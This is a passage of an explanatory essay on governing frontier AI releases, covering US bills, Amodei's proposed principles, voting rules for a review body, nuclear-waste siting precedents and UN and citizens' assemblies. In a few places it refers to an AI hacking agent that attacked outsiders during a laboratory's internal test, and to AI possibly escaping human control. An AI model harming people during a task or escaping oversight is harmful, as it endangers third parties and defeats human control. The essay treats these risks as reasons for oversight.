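An agency could also use purchasing conditions to influence releases, by buying only from laboratories that let the 12-member body review their most dangerous models before launch.

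### Public shares

In June 2026, Transformer reported that senior Trump administration officials had discussed acquiring stakes in the major AI companies, and that Sam Altman had suggested to the president that OpenAI could give the government shares voluntarily. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to tax the companies 50% of their stock and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund.

A public fund could own half of a company without controlling it. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so a fund with half of the ordinary shares would have only about 25% of the vote and could not elect any director without the founders' support. To gain control, the fund would need a law that also changed the voting rights.

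Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the public already owned about 26% of the company through the OpenAI Foundation. Many people disputed this, with good reason, because the public cannot appoint or remove any of the Foundation's directors.

Ownership also gives a government a reason to hurry, which makes shares a poor way to decide which risks to take, even though they spread the profits of AI well. If a six-month delay lowers the value of the fund, ministers who want to spend its income will be tempted to approve the release.

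Board seats are more useful, because directors see documents that outsiders don't. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. A law could similarly reserve seats on a laboratory's board for people from outside the laboratory. One such director on a board of seven would learn about a dangerous test early but could lose every vote six to one.

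### Licences and stop orders in Congress

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would move the United States towards such a system. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

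| Bill | Position on 4 December 2026 | Who tests models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Trahan, without its original Republican partner | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse every advanced model before release |
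| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act changed the most. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision keeps state laws that protect people better. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

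The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders, so the clinic might at least be able to sue. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The secretary of commerce could issue emergency stop orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

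Other proposals deal only with emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, so it would not have applied to that attack. In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state set safety standards, order an immediate shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

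All these proposals give the power to officials or to the assessors they license. Consumer groups have mostly asked for the same thing. In a September letter published by the campaign group ARI (2026), organisations including Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged the Senate to let the government, rather than companies, set binding standards, but did not ask for seats for consumers.

Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. To override a presidential veto, Democrats would need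 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal law. His September essay had relied on voluntary steps at first. This one would give a government agency the power to stop a company, including Anthropic:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
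2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators from the government or from licensed private organisations.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
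5. **Pacing.** An agency would decide what safety and security a model of a given capability needs, and block models that fell short.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, reports that Amodei names CAISI as a suitable agency for the fifth task. Affected people would hold none of these powers, although voters would have some indirect control over the agency.

Anthropic has taken some steps without a law requiring them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists a 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on its successors, a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and a pause in general releases of new frontier models until the company's safeguards against misuse improve. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

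In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would delay the loss of control by only 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would delay the loss of control by 360 to 540 days, which is a good argument for a law that binds everyone.

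Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a bill that puts it into practice. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That industry draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. He suggests writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly, which seems a fair test.

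A more basic doubt is whether anyone can do the regulator's job. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model could become, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. This uncertainty makes release more likely if the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, but makes delay more likely if the company must prove that it is safe.

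| Power | Proposal | Who would hold it | Would affected people hold any? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice | Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed auditors | No |
| Purchasing condition | People's AI Constitution Council | 100 Americans chosen by lot | Yes, over models' behaviour |
| Shares | Sanders's stock tax | A public fund | Only indirectly, as voters |
| Licence | MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | No |
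| Power to block | FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts; Amodei's principles | Federal officials | No |
| Emergency shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act; California's recommendations | Federal or state officials | No |

### How many votes it takes

If affected people get the power to block a release, they need a voting rule. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what rule people would choose before they knew which decisions were coming. If a proposal needs only a few votes, other people can easily impose a harmful decision on you. Buchanan and Tullock called the expected loss an external cost. If a proposal needs many votes, the decision-making cost is higher, because agreement takes longer and the last few members can demand favours for their support.

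When more members must agree to a decision, each member faces less harm from decisions made by others. That harm reaches zero when everyone must agree, because you can then refuse anything that would hurt you. But reaching agreement takes more time and effort, and the increase is steepest near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the harm and effort combined, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no general reason for that rule to be half the members plus one.

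Suppose the 12-member body needs k votes to approve a release. Let the external cost be H × (1 − k/12), where H measures how much harm a bad decision could do, and let the decision-making cost be k². For an ordinary model with an H of 168, the total is lowest at seven votes: 70 + 49 = 119. For a more dangerous model with an H of 240, it is lowest at ten: 40 + 100 = 140. Greater potential harm therefore justifies a larger majority, although the numbers are invented and one vote more or less barely changes the total.

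The model leaves out the harm done by blocking a proposal, such as the death of a patient waiting for a medicine. Unanimity protects a member from proposals she opposes, but it also lets any other member veto one she needs. In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae compared voting rules by how often a member would be on the losing side. A simple majority serves her best if she is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. Requiring a larger majority makes sense when a wrong release is worse than a wrong delay. That is usually true of publishing an AI model's weights, but often not of offering a service that the company can switch off.

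### Six laboratories and twenty vetoes

At present, each laboratory mostly decides for itself, so the most optimistic one can decide for everyone, even if all of them are careful. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. Suppose that six laboratories could each release the same harmful agent, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all six judge it correctly is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 47%.

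Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that anyone who could act alone defer to the group in such cases. Requiring four of the six laboratories to agree before release would cut the chance of a mistake from 47% to about 0.1%.

Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite error. If each of 20 veto-holders independently has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good release, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring several votes to block a release lowers that chance, but it also makes a dangerous release more likely to go ahead when few members recognise the danger.

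| Members needed to block, out of 20 | Good release wrongly blocked | Danger missed if each member has a 20% chance of seeing it | Danger missed if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1% | Almost never |
| 3 | 8% | 21% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 63% | 0.6% |

When members are well informed, requiring three or five of them to block a deployment leads to few mistakes, whether wrongly blocking or wrongly allowing it. Paying for good expert advice may therefore prevent more mistakes than adding vetoes.

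All these figures hold only if people make mistakes independently. But laboratories use similar tests and hire one another's staff, and members of a body hear the same witnesses. If the six laboratories always agreed, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% instead of 47%. If the 20 veto-holders always agreed, they would wrongly block a good release 5% of the time instead of 64%. If each group made one shared judgement half the time and independent judgements the rest of the time, the figures would be about 28% and 35%.

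Members who think alike can't correct one another. If 20 members each have an independent 20% chance of seeing a danger, the chance that at least one sees it is 99%, but if they always agree, it is 20%. Requiring four of six laboratories to agree would not help either if they all think alike, because all six would make the same mistake. A body therefore benefits from members with different knowledge, such as a nurse, a security tester and someone drawn by lot, and from witnesses whom the laboratory did not choose.

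The 12-member body could reasonably require seven votes to approve an ordinary release and ten for one that could do severe, irreversible harm. Any three members could then block a release in the higher-risk group. The hospitals and clinics have three nominees, so they could stop the hacking agent's release without help, but a single stubborn or bribed member could not. With the same 5% error rate, the body would wrongly block a good release about 2% of the time, compared with 46% if every member had a veto. Members who blocked a release would have to publish their reasons and a date for another vote.

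### Towns that could refuse nuclear waste

Under Sweden's Environmental Code, the government normally cannot permit a nuclear waste repository unless the municipal council agrees, although it can override a refusal in narrow circumstances. SKB, a company owned by the nuclear industry, first looked for a site in the north. Residents voted no in referendums in Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and SKB left both towns. It then focused on places that already had nuclear plants, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over Oskarshamn.

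Before the site was chosen, both municipalities had agreed on a package of local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor, with three-quarters going to whichever one did not get the repository, so the money was compensation for taking part rather than a bribe for saying yes. Municipalities could also use the national nuclear waste fund to pay for their own reviews. Östhammar's council approved the repository in 2020, the government approved it in 2022, and construction started in January 2025, almost 30 years after the Storuman vote.

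Even a process that depends on consent has to settle whose consent counts. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities in 2010 to volunteer to host a nuclear waste site, and 22 expressed interest. In November 2024, it chose a site in northwestern Ontario after the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue. Eagle Lake First Nation then went to court because the organization had not treated it as a host.

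Both countries found willing hosts, which is good evidence that a veto doesn't always lead to paralysis. But when a town refused, the project went elsewhere, and the waste could stay in storage in the meantime. A hacking agent sold online reaches every town at once, so a refusal would stop its release entirely. A 30-year search would also be far too slow for a model that may be obsolete within a year. The financial arrangement would suit AI better. The laboratory could pay for the clinics' repairs and for a security adviser of their own, whether or not the clinics' nominees approved the release.

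### The balloon that did not fly

People without a veto can sometimes stop a project too. Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx to study whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They hoped to test their balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing any particles. That February, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in four countries, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter of protest. They said that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop.

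The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the researchers agreed. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The committee could only advise, but a university with a reputation to protect found its advice hard to ignore. A laboratory with billions of dollars at stake might ignore such advice more easily. The flight would have done almost no harm, and the protest was mainly about where the research might lead. The Saami had no say in that larger question, so they contested the flight instead. An AI body that can rule only on individual releases should expect similar protests over minor ones. It could avoid some of them if it could also regularly debate what laboratories should be building.

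### Delay and its costs

Opponents argue that any power to block will slow useful products and favour large companies. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) says that big firms can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. It also points out that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and that GPT-2 now looks primitive.

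The worry about new competitors is a good reason to limit review to the few most capable models. Laboratories can raise false alarms, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but the company released the full model about nine months after announcing the first version, and the wait did little apparent harm. Delaying a model that could design medicines would do more harm, as Bostrom's calculations show, unless the body let medical researchers use it in the meantime.

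Observer compares AI with pharmaceuticals, where companies can keep inventing drugs while regulators test them before they reach pharmacies. The American drug regulator's deadline is usually ten months for a standard review and six for an urgent one, and a drug does not go on sale automatically if the regulator misses it. An AI body could work much faster by agreeing its tests in advance and running them while the laboratory runs its own. It would also need enough staff to meet its deadlines, because delays would harm the public, as late drug reviews harm patients.

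The comparison with drugs works less well for internal use, because an AI agent can attack another company while still in the laboratory, whereas a drug stored there does nothing. A power that applies only from release would not cover this danger, but the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's principles both would.

### Competition with China

Hot Air objects that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories. It reports that Chinese laboratories published the weights of new flagship models almost every month in 2026, and that one of these models came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also opposed a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

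Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Two 90-day waits in a year would total about six months, which could be as long as the whole lead, but they would reduce the lead by less than that because people and older models would continue the research. A veto on selling a finished model would reduce it even less, since the laboratory could keep and improve the model. Blocking training would reduce it more.

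China also restricts its own companies. According to Observer, some generative AI services there must pass security assessments and register their algorithms, although the authorities are concerned as much with political content as with safety. So a country does not have to leave releases unregulated to compete.

Schiff uses competition as an argument for oversight. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he describes a collective action problem, in which a company that takes care falls behind one that doesn't, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. This supports common rules within the United States. By the same logic, countries need an agreement with each other, and until they have one, an American veto protects people only for a while. If a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable hacking agent six months after the 12-member body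 blocked the American one, the clinic would have gained six months to repair its server, which could still help a lot if somebody used the time to do it.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI is a mistake, even for those who care about democracy. He is not defending fast releases or American power.

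One of his objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds, because much of what AI developers do doesn't involve the kind of power that needs democratic authorisation. This is persuasive for a translation tool or a film recommendation, but much less so for a release that exposes everybody to a severe risk they cannot avoid.

Himmelreich also considers new participatory bodies redundant, since legislatures, courts and agencies already govern AI and citizens have some influence over them. In late 2026, though, the United States had no statute that let a regulator approve or refuse frontier models. If Congress creates such a regulator, Himmelreich's point becomes stronger, and it would make sense to put affected people inside it. The 12 members could sit on a committee of the regulator, use its staff and evaluators, and vote on the few releases it classed as most dangerous. Himmelreich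 already favours more democratic agencies, so the two approaches are closer than his title suggests.

His objection about resources applies to any such committee. People with money and flexible jobs have more time to participate, so a process meant to reduce injustice can add to it. Paying members, covering childcare and choosing some members by lot would help, as would meeting ten times a year instead of reviewing every product. The committee would still cost money that could go to ordinary inspectors, who would probably be a better investment for low-risk models.

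Himmelreich also warns that public attention is selective. Participants may concentrate on one striking technology and overlook duller ones that do more harm. A committee that spent a year on the hacking agent might miss the combined risk of 50 routine updates. Professional staff could track that risk and put it on the agenda, but the members would have to be willing to discuss it.

Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. If a hospital's software treats poor patients badly because the health system does, a seat on an AI committee will not fix the health system. That is true, but the clinic's complaint about the hacking agent is narrower. The clinic objects that a company it has never dealt with is about to put its patients at risk, and a vote on the release addresses that objection directly.

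## Including people in countries without frontier laboratories

If Congress put a committee of affected people inside a federal regulator, its members would probably all be Americans. People in the United States are about 4% of humanity, and the roughly 155 million who voted for president in 2024 are about 2%. Congress answers to those voters, however fair the elections are.

Suppose that delaying the hacking agent would cost American businesses $100 million and save clinics abroad $300 million. The delay would do more good than harm, but a senator who listens carefully to voters would oppose it, because the people who would pay for it can vote in American elections and hardly any of those who would gain can. Foreigners also benefit when Congress blocks a model outright, but Congress could instead ban sales only at home. Under the all-affected principle, the clinic in Nairobi has as strong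 a claim to a say as a clinic in Ohio.

Most governments have little influence either. Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, created two bodies to deal with non-military AI. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair must come from a developed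 country and the other from a developing one.

The panel's rules call for geographical balance but set no regional quotas. Europe has 12 of the 40 members, according to a count by the Greek technology site InfoCom that includes Russia and Turkey. That is 30% of the panel, though Europe has about a tenth of the world's people. Members serve in a personal capacity, so even an expert from Nairobi would have no duty to ask the clinic what it wanted.

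The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel published its first report on 1 July. Its members warned that science cannot yet guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious use, according to Free Times' *UN AI Summit in Geneva Urges Global Guardrails* (2026). A government without its own AI researchers can use this as evidence not commissioned by any laboratory. But the panel's reports have to be "non-prescriptive", so it could describe the dangers of a hacking agent but could not recommend keeping the agent off the market.

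### Two days in Geneva

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, though other counts are higher.

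Participants heard the panel's findings and debated safety, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building (help with computers, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The people who sent submissions were not a random sample, but this is some reason to doubt that a government's priorities match those of people outside it.

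EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the speeches, found more common ground among states on giving every country access to AI and the means to govern it than on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on international human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Turkey and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to AI could help the clinic if it included someone to repair the clinic's server.

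The main product was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs published in September. They wrote that no government, company or institution could govern AI alone, but that states still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance. The summary is the co-chairs' account of the discussion, so no state has to act on it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum.

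The second session of the Global Dialogue on AI, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task than the first because its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The General Assembly may then decide, at a review planned for September 2027, whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Poorer countries may struggle to attend the session because their travel support depends on voluntary donations.

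António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table". Countries can speak there, but they cannot vote on or veto a release. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that someone in Geneva asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer poorer countries more than "a performative seat". Baerbock conceded that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible.

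### Summits by invitation

A separate series of AI summits has taken place in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and, in February 2026, India. The host government chooses the theme and the guests, so a region's influence depends partly on who is hosting. Signing the declarations is voluntary, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the one in Paris in 2025. Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights and technology, says that the summits and the Dialogue have produced few lasting ways of acting together. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) quotes this assessment and adds that governments don't agree on what AI governance is for.

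Companies have had less trouble getting invitations. Obsolete notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis sat at the same table as G7 leaders in June. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in Geneva just after the Dialogue, has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE. Stokel-Walker found no civil society groups on it.

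| Body | Who chooses the members | How regions are represented | Result in 2026 | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Secretary-general recommends, General Assembly appoints | Geographical balance, at most two people per nationality | First report, then short briefs | No |
| Global Dialogue | All governments may attend; the Assembly's president appoints the co-chairs | Equal standing for each state | Geneva session and summary | No |
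| AI summits | Host government invites | No fixed rule | Delhi summit | No |

### An assembly independent of governments and laboratories

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang propose a global assembly of ordinary citizens that reflects humanity's diversity and belongs to no laboratory or national government. Its main purpose would be to help rivals trust one another enough to slow down.

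The argument relies on a problem from game theory called the stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and chases the hare only because he doubts that the others will stay. Landemore and Tang compare the stag to AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare to a temporary lead over rivals.

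Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two governments, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will slow down, it expects 5 from slowing down and 6 from racing, so it races. At 70%, it expects 7 from slowing down, so it slows down. Both governments will slow down without being forced if each thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do so.

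Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could do the verification. In his September essay, Amodei pledged to admit them, and Altman made the same pledge within hours. But evaluators who are brought in by laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds are unlikely to reassure a rival government. Members of a global assembly would have less reason to favour one country's companies.

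The proposal depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 12, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does, and no witness can change that. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the UN in September that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and meant to stay there. That sounds like someone who values the lead for itself. A president who came to believe that the race could kill Americans too might value the lead less.

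Verification may be a bigger obstacle than finding a witness. The evaluators have access because American companies promised it. Citizens chosen by lot cannot discover a secret training run in China or Nevada, so the assembly could confirm only what inspectors were able to see.

### A consultation through chatbots

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggested starting with the companies, because they already reach so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta report similar numbers for their assistants. Landemore would prefer a slower, in-person process but doubts there is time for it.

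The process would have three tiers:

1. Within months, AI models would ask people around the world what they want AI to do and never do, and draft a short statement from the answers. The organisers would publish regional differences as well as areas of agreement.
2. Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a final global assembly. The UN would convene it, and it could approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

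The technology for the first tier exists. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. But those were private interviews about how people used AI, so they don't show that strangers can agree on rules.

The sample would also be badly skewed, because about 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity, are offline, according to the UN's telecommunications agency. Some of the clinic's patients may be among them. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. That is a reason to treat the first draft as provisional, but the draft may be hard to change once governments and companies begin to cite it.

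AI models could distort the answers too. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but the same few companies would still control the models, so the human discussion in the second tier is essential.

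Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the resulting constitution would not be enforceable in court, but campaigners could cite it and governments might face consequences for ignoring it. Landemore suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. This threat would work best against countries that rely on foreign chips and would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

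### Global assemblies so far

Campaigners held a global citizens' assembly on the climate in 2021. They picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local organisations recruited candidates there. A second lottery then chose 100 members, balanced by features such as age, sex and education. The members met online with interpreters for 68 hours and presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Governments did not have to reply to it. The assembly showed that people without a shared language, and in some cases without reliable internet, could deliberate together. But with one member for every 80 million people, a country with Kenya's population had about an even chance of having a member.

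Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described plans for a successor that would begin with climate and COP30, the 2025 UN conference, and could later take up AI. The largest comparable exercise on digital technology was Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss a question that Meta had chosen about its own product.

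The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give community assemblies and global deliberation a central place in international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. It published a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

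A local assembly would suit the clinic, since a nurse could attend one after work and talk about the clinic's own server. But communities that organise an assembly will tend to have an active charity or university nearby, so even a hundred assemblies would not be a representative sample of the world. The campaign's success will depend mostly on whether the governments in New York agree to hear the results and respond to them.

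### Joint oversight by elected governments

Amodei's suggestion would leave governments in charge. In a September interview with CBS, Jo Ling Kent asked him whether he would give up the technology to the government. Amodei said yes to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. When Kent pressed him, he softened this to "some kind of joint governance" by democracies and said he did not know about handing over the company.

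A group of elected governments has advantages over any UN body. Its members could each pass the same law and enforce it in their own courts, and the United States is among them. If a release needed approval from several governments, one bad election would not remove the safeguard.

Much would depend on which countries counted as democracies, though. The G7 countries have just under 10% of the world's people. Adding India would raise this to about 27%, but political scientists disagree about whether India is a democracy. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, classes it as an electoral autocracy, while the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. China's 1.4 billion people would have no part. Kenya might get in, but if it didn't, the clinic would depend on eight or ten foreign governments instead of one.

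### Dividing 1,000 seats

A global body also has to decide how many seats each country gets. The table divides 1,000 seats in three ways: by population, equally among the UN's 193 members, and by exposure to attacks that interrupt medical treatment. The populations are approximate. The exposure figures are invented for illustration, using a yearly chance of interruption per person of 1% in the United States and the EU, 4% in Africa, where fewer clinics can afford repairs, and 2% everywhere else.

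| Country or region | Population (millions) | Seats by population | Equal seats per country | Seats by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 | 42 | 5 | 18 |
| European Union (27 countries) | 450 | 54 | 140 | 24 |
| China | 1,413 | 170 | 5 | 149 |
| India | 1,477 | 178 | 5 | 156 |
| Africa (54 countries) | 1,585 | 191 | 280 | 334 |
| Everyone else (109 countries) | 3,026 | 365 | 565 | 319 |

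Allocating seats by population would give India and China together more than a third of the seats. This treats individuals equally, but Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 47,000 people, would on average get about one seat in every 175 assemblies.

Giving every country an equal share of seats favors those with fewer than 43 million people, which is the world's population divided by the number of UN members, 193. It also favors regions made up of many states, so the EU, with less than a third of India's population, gets 28 times as many seats. The 97 smallest UN members could form a majority while representing about one person in 30.

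Allocating seats by exposure helps Africa most. Kenya, with about 59 million people, would get seven seats by population, five if every country had an equal share, and 12 by exposure. But whoever defines exposure largely determines how seats are divided. If the organisers counted lost money rather than missed treatment, and losses followed economic output, the United States would get about 260 seats instead of 18. A laboratory's home government would have a strong reason to prefer that measure.

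The best way to allocate seats depends on the task. An assembly that advises on what humanity wants from AI should probably allocate seats by population, while governments negotiating a treaty will almost certainly want equal shares. For a decision about one dangerous release, exposure is the best basis, provided that independent experts estimate it before anyone knows which release is coming. A guaranteed minimum for each region would protect small countries. The European Parliament makes a similar compromise by giving Malta six seats and Germany 96, though Germany has about 150 times as many people.

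### Speaking for people under autocratic rule

If governments fill the seats, China's 170 members will defend the position of leaders whom Chinese voters did not choose and cannot dismiss. But even an autocratic government can order repairs to hospital computers, keep a model out of the country and sign a treaty, and an agreement that left such governments out would protect fewer people. These are good reasons to negotiate with them, but there is much less reason to treat their votes as evidence of what their people want.

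One can infer little from UN votes like the one in November 2026. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, proposed a resolution on the UN's role in discussing AI. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Brazil and India voted for it alongside China and Iran, so the division was not simply between democracies and autocracies. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to attend the next Dialogue.

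Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as the majority rejecting delay, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). But 79 countries are only 41% of the UN's members, and no one consulted the North Korean public.

A bloc's statement can hide the views of its democratic members too. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China when the Assembly appointed the scientific panel. In Geneva, Uruguay's own statement included human rights, which the group's statement left out.

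Choosing members by lot would bypass governments only if they allowed it. An autocratic state could control the recruitment or punish members who criticised it. A similar worry arose over the scientific panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Ukraine objected to a Russian member who, it said, helped to run a leading state-owned bank. Secret ballots and anonymous speaking would give members some protection. Organisers could also publish who recruited the members in each country and whether officials interfered. If organisers could not recruit freely in a country, reporting its seats as vacant would be more honest than letting the government fill them, but its people would then lose their voice through no fault of their own.

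### When Washington and Beijing refuse

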